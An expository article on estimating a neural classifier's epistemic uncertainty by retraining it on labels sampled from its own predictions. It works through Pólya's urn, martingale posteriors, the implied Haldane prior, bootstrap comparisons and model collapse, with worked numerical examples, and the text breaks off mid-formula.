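# Estimating a neural classifier's uncertainty by retraining it on labels it has sampled itself

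## A class probability and the uncertainty about it

Retraining on sampled labels is a method for estimating how firmly the training data support a neural classifier's predictions. A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as X-ray scans or handwritten digits, into a fixed set of classes. For each input it gives every class a probability, but that number doesn't show how much data it is based on. The method draws labels from the network's own probabilities, trains the network further on them, and repeats this many times to see how much the probabilities change. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, where it is called predictive resampling, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to neural networks.

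### From an input to a probability

Take a network that receives an X-ray scan and estimates whether the bone will need a cast, an example from Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. The last layer of the network produces one number per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into class probabilities:

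pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, a gap of 2.2 gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

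Training adjusts the network's parameters, its weights and biases, to lower the log loss, also called cross-entropy. For a single example, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the observed label. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Berzal (2025) explains in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* that minimising this loss amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable.

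The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the slope of the log loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability of the class minus the label, which is 1 if the class occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose that the network cannot tell a group of scans apart, and that half of them needed a cast. At a prediction of 0.5, the slopes for the scans that needed a cast cancel the slopes for the others, so training stops changing the logit. The same would happen if the group held only two scans, one of each kind, because the fitted probability depends on the proportion of scans that needed a cast and not on the number of scans.

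### Two ways of arriving at 0.5

A city hospital might train such a network on 10,000 scans of one kind of fracture, half of them from patients who needed a cast. A village clinic might train its own on two such scans, one of them from a patient who needed a cast. Both networks would give a new scan of this kind a 0.5 probability of needing a cast. If the next patient needs one, the proportion of patients who needed a cast rises from 0.5 to 0.50005 in the hospital's data and from 0.5 to two thirds in the clinic's.

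The hospital's uncertainty is almost entirely aleatoric, meaning randomness in the label that would remain even if we knew the true class probabilities. The hospital knows that these fractures are toss-ups, at least as far as anyone can tell from the scan. The clinic also has a lot of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the class probabilities themselves. Perhaps the fractures are toss-ups, or perhaps nine in ten need a cast and the clinic happened to see one of the exceptions. Jain and Bates (2025) point out in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that more training data of the same sort can help with epistemic uncertainty, whereas aleatoric uncertainty calls for richer data about each case.

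That last point also shows that the boundary between the two depends on modelling choices. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from only its price and floor area. Many houses with identical figures have different outcomes, which looks like chance until the location is added and explains much of the difference. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats the split as a modelling convention that depends on the chosen features and model class. Once the features and the model are fixed, though, the distinction between the hospital and the clinic is real.

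The class probability often correlates with epistemic uncertainty, but it does not measure it and cannot separate the hospital from the clinic. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note that a digit classifier's softmax layer can learn an in-between probability for a digit that looks halfway between a 1 and a 7, but that nothing in the layer itself lowers its confidence on a picture of clothing. Yet in the studies they reviewed, simple confidence scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images fairly well, scoring between 75% and 99%, where guessing scores 50%. They attribute this to the way deep networks arrange their internal features.

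### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive

Bayesian statistics deals with the problem by considering many candidate parameter settings instead of one. A coin can illustrate this. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), a paper about getting networks to estimate how uncertain their predicted probabilities are, contrasts a coin known to be fair with a coin biased in an unknown direction. Suppose the biased coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1.

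The prior, p(θ), is the weight that each parameter setting θ gets before any data arrive. Here it is one half for each of the two settings.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given setting. For a classifier with independent examples it is a product over the training set:

p(D | θ) = Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

where D stands for the data, xᵢ for an input and yᵢ for its label. After a single toss that lands heads, the likelihood is 0.9 under one setting and 0.1 under the other.

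The posterior is the updated weight, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) p(D | θ)

With equal priors, the posterior probability after one head is 0.9 for the coin that favours heads and 0.1 for the coin that favours tails.

The posterior predictive, finally, is the probability of the next label, averaged over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

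For the coin, the integral is a sum of two terms, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It was 0.5 before the toss, so one observation moved the prediction by 0.32, whereas the prediction for the fair coin would have stayed at 0.5 after any number of tosses.

A network may have thousands or billions of parameters, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that the exact posterior can be computed only for the simplest networks. Ordinary training avoids the problem by choosing one set of parameters and using its output directly, without averaging. This output is called the plug-in predictive.

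Confusing the posterior predictive with the posterior is an easy mistake to make, and a serious one in this subject. The posterior predictive is a single probability for each class, and putting error bars on it would change what it means. The posterior is a distribution over class probabilities, and its width measures the uncertainty about them. Before the first toss, the posterior for the biased coin has half its weight at 0.1 and half at 0.9, while the posterior for the fair coin has all its weight at 0.5. Both distributions average to the same posterior predictive of 0.5. Averaging may improve a network's predictions, but the average alone cannot distinguish the two coins.

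### Measuring the spread

In practice, one uses a finite number of copies of the network, each with its own parameters, and records the probability each copy assigns to the same class for the same input. The spread is the variation among these probabilities. If the copies are draws from the posterior, the spread estimates the posterior's width, and the average of the probabilities estimates the posterior predictive.

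The most direct measure of this uncertainty is the standard deviation of the class probability across copies. An interval is often easier to read. With 1,000 copies, one can discard the 25 lowest and 25 highest probabilities and report the range of the rest. A separate test is needed to check whether such ranges contain the true probability as often as they should.

Mutual information sums up all the classes in one number. It builds on the entropy of a set of class probabilities:

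H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy has a direct link to training. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, recall the result that entropy is the log loss one should expect from one's own probabilities, supposing that they are right. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

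MI = H(average of the copies) − average of H(each copy)

Suppose that two copies of the network give "cast" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Each copy has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the mean individual entropy is also 0.325. The mutual information is the difference, 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If both copies instead give 0.5, the average and its entropy stay the same, but each copy also has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the mutual information is zero. The mean individual entropy is usually taken to measure aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. In the first case, finding out which copy is right should improve the log loss by 0.368 nats on average.

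A few more pairs show how the measures behave.

| Probabilities from two copies | Average | Standard deviation | Entropy of the average | Mean individual entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.311 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
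| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The same standard deviation of 0.05 gives almost three times as much mutual information around a class probability of 0.1 as around 0.5. Jain and Bates explain that, for two classes and a small spread, mutual information is roughly the variance of the class probability p divided by 2p(1 − p), and this divisor shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. They also prove that, when a model's assumptions hold, mutual information falls in proportion to 1/n as the number of training examples n grows, as a measure of reducible uncertainty should.

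Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that mutual information is not highest when ignorance is greatest. The conventional picture of complete ignorance about a class probability is a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which has a mutual information of only 0.193 nats, about half that of the copies at 0.9 and 0.1. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that, with finite data, mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate can be badly off because it relies on the model's present beliefs. If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, for example, neither candidate setting is correct. The posterior will eventually settle on 0.9, and the actual log loss will rise from 0.693 to 0.76 instead of falling to the expected 0.325.

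*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the variance of the label instead of its entropy. For a given class, the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the copies, and the epistemic part is the variance of p. The copies at 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to the total variance of 0.25. This version avoids the objections of Wimmer and colleagues, and its epistemic part is the square of the standard deviation. Mutual information is still more common, and it seems sensible to report it with the standard deviation, since the two can rank inputs differently.

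### Calibration is a different property

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, writes the condition for two classes as

P(Y = 1 | h(X) = p) = p for every p

where h(X) is the classifier's probability for class 1. Of all the scans that get a probability of 0.7, in other words, 70% should need a cast. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more.

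Calibration does not measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that half of all patients need a cast and that a specialist could reliably tell which ones from the scan. A network that has learned nothing about fractures and gives every scan a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of the scans do need a cast. Yet nearly all of its uncertainty is epistemic, since with enough training its predictions would move close to 0 or 1. Ahdritz and colleagues make the same point with their X-ray example, and they add that ordinary test data cannot show which kind of uncertainty is present if the predictor is unable to tell the scans apart. With one label per scan, ambiguous scans and clear-cut ones produce the same even mixture of labels. A second, independent label for each scan distinguishes the two cases, because two doctors will disagree about half of the ambiguous scans and none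 of the clear-cut ones. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, describe the extremes in terms of variance. The average probability is 1/2 in both cases, but the variance of the true class probability is 0 for the ambiguous images and 1/4 for the clear ones.

A classifier can be well calibrated even when its epistemic uncertainty is unknown. In *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It classified 98.77% of the test images correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.0012, or about a tenth of a percentage point. Its mutual information and its standard deviation across copies were both exactly zero. Both quantities measure disagreement between copies of a network, and here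 there was only one copy, so the zeros don't show that the network had nothing left to learn.

Retraining on sampled labels can produce more copies of the network. Each run starts from the fitted network, draws a label at random from its class probabilities for some input, and takes a training step on that label as if it were a real observation. It then repeats this with the updated network. Separate runs produce different final networks, and the spread of their probabilities for a given scan is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

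## How imagined labels produce a posterior: the case of simple counts

Retraining a classifier on labels it has sampled itself can show how far its probabilities might still move if more data came in, which is a measure of its uncertainty. It can't make the classifier more accurate on average, because the sampled labels contain no information that the classifier didn't already have. The uncertainty estimate is hard to verify in a neural network because nobody can compute the exact posterior for comparison. In the much simpler problem of counting labels, it can be proved by hand that the procedure gives a Bayesian posterior.

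### Uncertainty as missing data

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2022), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, attribute statistical uncertainty to observations that nobody has made yet. Suppose the village clinic, with its two scans, could look up the records of every patient who will ever have this kind of fracture. It would then know the proportion who need a cast, and all remaining uncertainty about a new patient would be aleatoric. The clinic has epistemic uncertainty only because it lacks those records.

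On this view, one can measure the uncertainty by repeatedly filling in the missing records at random. Predictive resampling fills them in one at a time and updates the prediction after each. Once there are enough imagined records, one computes the quantity of interest from the real and imagined records together. Each run gives one value, and only the imagined records differ between runs. Fong and colleagues call the distribution of these values over many runs the martingale posterior.

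The usual Bayesian calculation goes in the opposite direction, from a prior over the parameter to a posterior and then to predictions. If the predictions come from a conventional Bayesian model, both calculations give the same posterior. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. Under a standard normal prior, the exact posterior for the mean is centred at 1.84 and has a standard deviation of 0.30. In each run, they simulated 1,000 further observations and updated the estimate after every one. The distribution of the final estimates was very close to the exact posterior, and it converges to that posterior as the number of imagined observations goes to infinity.

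### Six cats and two dogs

A classifier is trained on eight identical pictures, six labeled "cat" and two labeled "dog". It cannot tell the pictures apart, so training brings its probability for "cat" to the share of cat labels, 0.75. We then draw a new label from that probability and add it to the data. The label is "cat" with probability 0.75, which raises the share to 7/9 ≈ 0.778, and "dog" with probability 0.25, which lowers it to 6/9 ≈ 0.667. Refitting brings the classifier's probability to the new share, and the next label is drawn from that. After two draws, the share is 0.8 with probability 0.583, 0.7 with probability 0.333, or 0.6 with probability 0.083.

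Probabilists know this procedure as Pólya's urn. In the classic version, someone draws a ball at random from an urn with balls of two colours, then returns it along with another ball of the same colour. Early draws change the share of each colour much more than late ones. Here, the first sampled label can move the share by as much as 0.083 and the thousandth by less than 0.001, so the share eventually settles in every run.

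Where it settles differs from run to run. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, remarks that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation before they understand this random limit. Its distribution has a simple form. If the urn starts with a balls of one colour and b of the other, the limiting share x of the first colour follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to

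xᵃ⁻¹ (1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹

Six cats and two dogs give a Beta(6,2) distribution for the long-run proportion of cats, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.144. The middle 95% of runs end between 0.42 and 0.96. One run in sixteen ends below 0.5, which means most such pictures are dogs in that run.

The clinic and the city hospital both start at 0.5, but the same calculation gives them different uncertainties. The clinic's urn holds one label of each kind, so its limit follows Beta(1,1), the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which has a standard deviation of 0.289. The hospital's urn holds 5,000 of each, and its runs end with a standard deviation of only 0.005.

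### Why the share settles, and why its limit is a posterior

The share of cats is a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is always its current value. For the first draw this is easy to confirm: 0.75 × 0.778 + 0.25 × 0.667 = 0.75. In general, if the share among N labels is s, one more sampled label changes it by

(label − s) / (N + 1)

where the label counts as 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Since the label is "cat" with probability s, the expected change is zero. Shirvaikar (2025), in *Prediction-powered machine learning for model selection and uncertainty*, describes a martingale as learning without systematic drift. That is what one should want here, because imagined labels are no reason to think cats more or less common than before.

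Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that stays within fixed bounds converges with probability one. To see why, suppose a gambler treats the share as a price, buying whenever it falls below 0.6 and selling whenever it rises above 0.7. Each completed trade earns at least 0.1, and a trade still open at the end loses at most 0.6. Because the expected next price always equals the current one, no strategy makes a profit on average. The completed trades can therefore earn at most 0.6 on average, so the price makes at most six such upward swings on average, however long the game lasts. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of prices, so the share cannot keep swinging between any two values and must settle.

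For the limit to be a Bayesian posterior, the sampled labels must not only converge in proportion but also be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probability. Starting from counts of six cats and two dogs, drawing a cat and then a dog has probability 6/8 × 2/9 = 1/6, and drawing a dog and then a cat has probability 2/8 × 6/9, which is also 1/6. The same holds for longer sequences, because reordering the labels only reorders the numerators and leaves the denominators as 8, 9, 10 and so on.

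Bruno de Finetti showed that any infinite exchangeable sequence of two-valued outcomes has the same probabilities as a two-stage experiment, in which someone picks a coin with a random bias and then tosses it forever. The share of heads converges to the coin's bias. For the urn, the bias has a Beta(6,2) distribution, so the sampled labels behave as if someone had drawn a class probability from Beta(6,2) and labelled every new picture by tossing a coin with that probability. A Bayesian whose posterior is Beta(6,2) assigns the same probabilities to future labels. Running the urn for long enough reveals the drawn probability, so each run amounts to one draw from the posterior.

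Pal and Mesikepp (2025), in *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods*, confirm this for an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, without using de Finetti's theorem. They compare the urn with a coin whose probability of heads is drawn from a uniform distribution. After k heads in n tosses, the chance of another head is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is also the chance of drawing a colour from the urn when k of the first n draws were that colour.

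Pemantle writes that the exchangeability of the draws "appears to be a stroke of luck", and most processes of this kind lack it. Fong and colleagues use a weaker condition: given the data so far, each future observation has the same distribution as the next one. Under this condition, the predictions converge, and the average of their limits equals the starting prediction. But the resulting distribution need not be the posterior under any prior, so a conventional Bayesian could reasonably ask what it means.

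### The prior implied by refitting

Nobody chose a prior for the urn, yet its limit is a posterior, so a prior must have come in somewhere. To find it, compare the urn with an ordinary Bayesian calculation. If p is the probability of "cat", the likelihood of the eight real labels is p⁶(1 − p)². A uniform prior leaves that shape unchanged, and the posterior is Beta(7,3), with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.138. The urn's density is proportional to p⁵(1 − p) instead. Dividing it by the likelihood leaves

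1 / (p(1 − p))

Statisticians call this the Haldane prior, after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. It puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, and it is not a true probability distribution because the area under its curve is infinite. The posterior is a proper distribution as long as both labels occur in the data. If all eight pictures were cats, the share would start at 1 and every sampled label would be "cat".

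The Haldane prior enters because refitting uses the plug-in predictive. After six cats and two dogs, the fitted probability of another cat is 6/8, and the Haldane prior is the one for which the posterior predictive is also 6/8. Under a uniform prior, the posterior predictive is 7/10, which follows Laplace's rule of adding one to each count before dividing. Putting an extra ball of each colour in the urn at the start gives Beta(7,3), the posterior under the uniform prior. Choosing a prior is therefore equivalent here to choosing a rule for updating the prediction.

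Fong and colleagues recommend the method partly because it spares people from assigning probabilities to parameters that may have no real-world meaning. They accept that specifying the predictions is still subjective, but consider it no more so than choosing a statistical model. The urn example suggests a further limit to this advantage, because a refitting rule can introduce a rather extreme prior that nobody intended.

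The uniform prior also has problems. Shirvaikar recounts that nineteenth-century critics such as George Boole and John Venn found cases where it led to unreasonable conclusions. It is also not uniform when p is expressed in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the scale of a classifier's logits. On that scale, the Haldane prior is flat. Shirvaikar also cites the statistician Stephen Stigler's point that Bayes defended the uniform prior with an argument about future observations. Bayes argued that if we know nothing about an event, then in ten trials every number of successes from zero to ten should be equally likely. Pal and Mesikepp prove that the urn with one ball of each colour has this property.

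With more data, the choice of prior hardly matters. For 600 cats and 200 dogs, the posterior mean is 0.750 under the Haldane prior and 0.749 under the uniform prior, and the standard deviation is 0.015 under both.

### How many labels to add

No actual run can go on for ever, and stopping early makes the spread too small. By how much follows from the variance of a single label, which is s(1 − s) when the share is s. At the start this is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, all of it within the one fitted model. As runs diverge, part of this variance turns into variance between runs, while the total stays at 0.1875 because the average share never changes. Adding one sampled label to N existing ones multiplies the expected variance within a run by

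1 − 1/(N + 1)²

With eight starting labels, the factors are 80/81, 99/100, 120/121 and so on, and their product approaches 8/9. The remaining ninth of 0.1875 is the urn's variance, 0.0208, which gives a standard deviation of 0.144.

Stopping the product after m sampled labels, with n real ones, gives the variance of the share at that point:

p(1 − p)/(n + 1) × m/(n + m)

Here p is the original share. The first factor is the variance of the limit, and the second is the fraction of that variance reached after m sampled labels. Doubling the dataset (m = n) gives half the variance and about 71% of the standard deviation. Reaching 90% of the variance takes nine sampled labels for every real one, or 72 labels for the eight pictures and 90,000 for the hospital.

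Pal and Mesikepp ran their urn for 1,000 steps and observed that very little changed after the first 100 or so. Their urn started with only two balls, so by the formula the variance reaches 100/102, or 98%, of its limit after 100 steps. The hospital would need 490,000 sampled labels to reach the same percentage, so a number of steps that is enough for a small dataset may be far too few for a large one. In this simple case, though, multiplying the standard deviation by √((n + m)/m) restores its limiting value.

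If only eight more pictures will ever exist, stopping after eight sampled labels gives the correct uncertainty about the share in all sixteen, a standard deviation of 0.102. Fong and colleagues point out that statisticians have long used this finite version in survey sampling and in monitoring ongoing clinical trials.

### Replacing the data instead of adding to them

One could also draw eight labels from the original share of 0.75, discard the real labels, and refit on the sampled ones. Refitting on a complete simulated dataset is called the parametric bootstrap. When the pictures are identical, it is the same as the statistician Bradley Efron's original bootstrap, which draws a new dataset from the old one with replacement. Fong and colleagues compare Efron's procedure with the urn and say the crucial difference is that the urn updates its prediction after every draw, while the bootstrap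 updates only once the whole dataset is complete. The bootstrap also shows how much the estimate would vary if someone collected the data again, whereas the urn shows how uncertain the true share is, given the data at hand.

The two answers are still close. One full replacement gives a standard deviation of √(0.1875/8) = 0.153, compared with 0.144 for the urn, and the gap shrinks as the dataset grows. Repeating the replacement causes a problem if each new set of eight is drawn from the share in the previous set. Each round then multiplies the expected variance within a run by 7/8. After ten rounds, 26% of that variance remains and the other 74% has become variance between runs, which gives a standard deviation of 0.37.

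| Procedure, starting from six cats and two dogs | Sampled labels per run | Standard deviation of the share |
|---|---|---|
| Add one label | 1 | 0.048 |
| Add eight labels | 8 | 0.102 |
| Add 80 labels | 80 | 0.138 |
| Add labels without end | unlimited | 0.144 |
| Replace all eight labels once | 8 | 0.153 |
| Replace all eight labels ten times | 80 | 0.372 |
| Replace all eight labels without end | unlimited | 0.433 |

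The average share is 0.75 in every row. With replacement, the share is also a martingale and Doob's theorem applies, but the share converges to 0 or 1. Three quarters of the runs end with only cats and one quarter with only dogs. In one run in ten, the first replacement already contains no dogs, so no later replacement can contain any. The standard deviation of 0.433 is that of a single label and does not depend on how much data there was.

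Labels drawn under repeated replacement are not exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence depends on its order. Eight cats followed by a dog is impossible, since the share of cats is 1 after eight cats, while a dog followed by eight cats has a probability of about 0.03. De Finetti's theorem requires exchangeability, so it doesn't apply here.

A larger dataset slows the drift towards 0 or 1 but doesn't stop it. With 10,000 labels, replacing the full set ten times still makes the standard deviation about 3.2 times as large as it should be. Replacing only a fixed fraction of the data in each round doesn't help either, because each new batch has the same weight as the one before and the share still drifts. The urn avoids this because every new label has less weight than the last. When a network takes training steps on sampled labels instead of refitting from scratch, the step size similarly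 affects how much weight new labels have.

### Model collapse

Repeated replacement also happens when researchers train a model on its own output, then train another on that model's output, and so on. Such models gradually lose the variety of the original data, which is called model collapse. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that when the model only counts words, this repeated training follows the Wright–Fisher process, the standard description in population genetics of how gene variants spread by chance. A word's expected share stays the same across generations, and its variance after one generation is p(1 − p)/M, where M is the number of sampled words. With eight labels in place of words, the square root of this variance is the 0.153 in the table. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, gives the matching formula for diversity,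 the chance that two random samples differ. Diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation, which for n = 8 is the factor of 7/8.

*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) uses a martingale argument to prove that pure replacement ends with all the probability on a single random outcome, and does so in finite time if the sample size is fixed. If each round also includes any fresh real data, the distribution instead keeps fluctuating around the real one.

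*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reported that models also avoid collapse when synthetic data are added to the old data instead of replacing them. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, compared accumulation with replacement on simple models that predict each word from the two before it, starting from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations of replacement, the training text retained 20% of its original rare words, as a calculation of random drift with no parameter fitted to the results had predicted. Accumulation necessarily retained 100%, because the original text stays in the training data. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen human text, is a fairer comparison. It rose by a factor of 7.7 under replacement and 1.3 under accumulation.

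Based on the urn, we would expect some deterioration as sampled labels accumulate in the training data. Each run ends at a random draw from the posterior, typically some distance from where it began. That distance is a problem for someone who wants to keep a model accurate, but its size over many runs is the measure of uncertainty we want here.

*Context Collapse* (2026) extends the contrast to linear regression, where the model generates numerical labels for random inputs and refits. If each round replaces the old data, the expected error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The regression coefficients have no upper or lower limit, so they can drift indefinitely instead of getting stuck at 0 or 1. If the new data are added to the old, the coefficients form a martingale and converge.

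Accumulating data does not prevent collapse in every model. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study repeated maximum likelihood estimation on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data. Under standard smoothness conditions, the error stays on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of samples in each round, provided that n grows slowly with the number of rounds. They also construct models that learn well from real data but can fail badly as early as the second generation, even with the original data retained. They think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. But one condition requires the data to constrain every direction in parameter space, which is doubtful for a network with far more parameters than training examples.

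Trained networks also depart from pure drift in ways that vary with their design. Gilestro found that networks generating sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, and so collapsed more slowly than drift predicts. An image autoencoder concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. Le found that a small pretrained language model, restarted from its original weights in every generation, retained 59% of its rare words after ten generations, although drift predicted 33%. The pretrained weights probably kept supplying the rare words. If a classifier had such a bias, training it on its own sampled labels would no longer produce a martingale. Its average class probability would shift from the starting value, and the runs would mix a systematic error with the spread they are supposed to measure.

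## How to retrain a network on its own sampled labels

A neural network can incorporate a sampled label only through training. The three main ways to do this all require labels drawn at random. One can train new networks on a complete set of sampled labels, add sampled labels to the real data in batches and refit, or take one small gradient step per label.

### Why the labels must be random

Suppose a network gives a picture a probability of 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog". One could train it further on the most likely class, on a label sampled from these probabilities, or on the probabilities themselves, known as a soft label. Training moves the "cat" logit in proportion to the label minus the predicted probability, so the three options have different effects.

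| Label | Push on the "cat" logit | Average push | Do copies differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely class | always +0.25 | +0.25 | no |
| Soft label | always 0 | 0 | no |
| Sampled label | +0.25 with probability 0.75, −0.75 with probability 0.25 | 0 | yes |

Training on the most likely class makes the network more and more confident. Starting from six cats and two dogs, the share of cats would go to 7/9, 8/10, 9/11 and so on towards 1. Training on soft labels, which are the predicted probabilities themselves, would keep the share at 0.75. In both cases, all copies of the network end in the same place, so there is no spread to measure. Sampled labels move the copies apart without pushing their average towards either class.

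Cui and Walker (2025), in *Martingale Posteriors from Score Functions*, prove that the average push is zero for every parameter of a model, under mild smoothness conditions. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so averaging over the possible labels gives

Σ_y p(y | x, θ) ∇ log p(y | x, θ) = Σ_y ∇p(y | x, θ) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, and a constant has no gradient.

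The proof only works if each label is sampled from the same parameters used to compute the gradient. Drawing all the labels from the original network at the start would be easier, but it would ruin the estimate. In the cat example, adding 80 labels drawn at a fixed probability of 0.75 gives a standard deviation of 0.044, whereas the urn gives 0.138. Adding more labels at that fixed probability shrinks the standard deviation further, because the share of cats in a large sample approaches 0.75.

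Retraining on most likely or soft labels can make a classifier more accurate when some of its training labels are wrong. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (Javanmard, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions. Full retraining replaces every given label with the model's most likely class, while consensus-based retraining keeps only the examples where that class matches the given label. Self-distillation trains a second network on the soft labels of the first, and the gradient is not zero because the second network has different parameters. The paper also derives the best way to combine the prediction with the given label for two simple statistical models. In one of them, the best target is the expected true label, conditional on both. Retraining can help because a prediction draws on many examples and so may correct an error in one label. But the targets contain no randomness,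 so retraining on them can't show how uncertain the result is.

### Training on a complete set of new labels

The parametric bootstrap is the simplest of the three procedures:

1. Train a network on the n real examples.
2. For each training input, draw one label from the network's class probabilities.
3. Train a new network on the same inputs with only the sampled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K new networks, always sampling from the network in step 1.

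Sampling from the newest network instead would lead to the drift that repeated replacement causes in the counting case.

*Semi-Parametric Uncertainty Bounds for Binary Classification* (2019) gives a formula for step 2 when the two labels are +1 and −1. If f(x) is the model's average label for an input x, the probability of +1 is (f(x) + 1)/2. For example, an average label of 0.5 means +1 has a probability of 0.75.

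*A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference* (Milios, Michiardi and Filippone, 2020) uses a different version for regression, where the labels are numbers. It adds random noise to each observed number instead of to the network's prediction. Each copy of the network also starts from its own set of weights drawn from the prior and is pulled back towards them during training. Adding noise to the observed labels doesn't carry over to classification. The best-fitting distribution for a single "cat" label gives "cat" a probability of 1, so resampling would only return the original label. A classifier therefore has to sample from probabilities that reflect many examples. A network that has memorised its training labels will also mostly return those labels.

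### Adding labels in batches

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Uncertainty Quantification for Near-Bayes Optimal Algorithms*, keep the real data and alternate between sampling and refitting:

1. Train the network on the n real examples.
2. Draw a batch of b labels from the current network.
3. Add the batch to the real examples and all earlier batches.
4. Refit the network on the enlarged dataset, starting from its current parameters where possible.
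5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the run has sampled m labels.
6. Carry out the whole procedure K times.

If the pictures are identical and labels are added one at a time, this procedure is equivalent to the urn. Larger batches need fewer refits, but they make the spread too small because all labels in a batch are drawn from the same probabilities. For example, adding eight labels to the six cats and two dogs in a single batch gives a standard deviation of 0.077, compared with 0.102 for the urn.

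To correct for this and for stopping after a finite number of labels, Wang and Holmes offer a rule of thumb that raises the variance by a fraction of roughly b/n + n/m. Their experiments with diffusion models, which are networks that generate data by gradually removing noise, used batches of b = 0.1n labels and a total of m = 6n sampled labels. With these settings, the rule adds 27% to the variance, or about 13% to the standard deviation. For a large dataset of identical pictures, the exact correction to the variance would be 23%. Wang and Holmes expect the rule to overcorrect somewhat for neural networks, because it also increases the variation from random starting weights. They suggest treating the uncorrected and corrected intervals as lower and upper bounds on the uncertainty.

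### Holding the old fit in place

Refitting causes a problem if the original training stopped early, as it usually does with neural networks. People stop before the training loss reaches its minimum because a network that trains for too long starts to memorise its labels and gets worse at predicting new ones. The loss on the real labels can therefore still fall, so if training resumes on real and sampled labels together, every copy moves further towards memorising the real ones. This shifts the class probabilities regardless of which labels were sampled, so they no longer form a martingale.

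To prevent this, Wang and Holmes adopt an objective from work by Bae and colleagues on influence functions. The new parameters minimise

Σ_old D(f(x), f_old(x)) + Σ_new ℓ(f(x), y)

where f(x) stands for the network's logits, f_old(x) for its logits before the refit, and ℓ for the log loss. The first sum runs over all examples already in the dataset and the second over the new batch. D is a Bregman divergence:

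D(f, f_old) = ℓ(f, y) − ℓ(f_old, y) − ∇ℓ(f_old, y) · (f − f_old)

The modified loss is the ordinary loss on the old examples minus its linear approximation at the old logits. It is zero at the old logits and never negative elsewhere, because the log loss is convex in the logits. The old examples therefore no longer drive further training and only penalize changes in the network's predictions.

With the log loss, the observed label y cancels out of the formula, which becomes

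D = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

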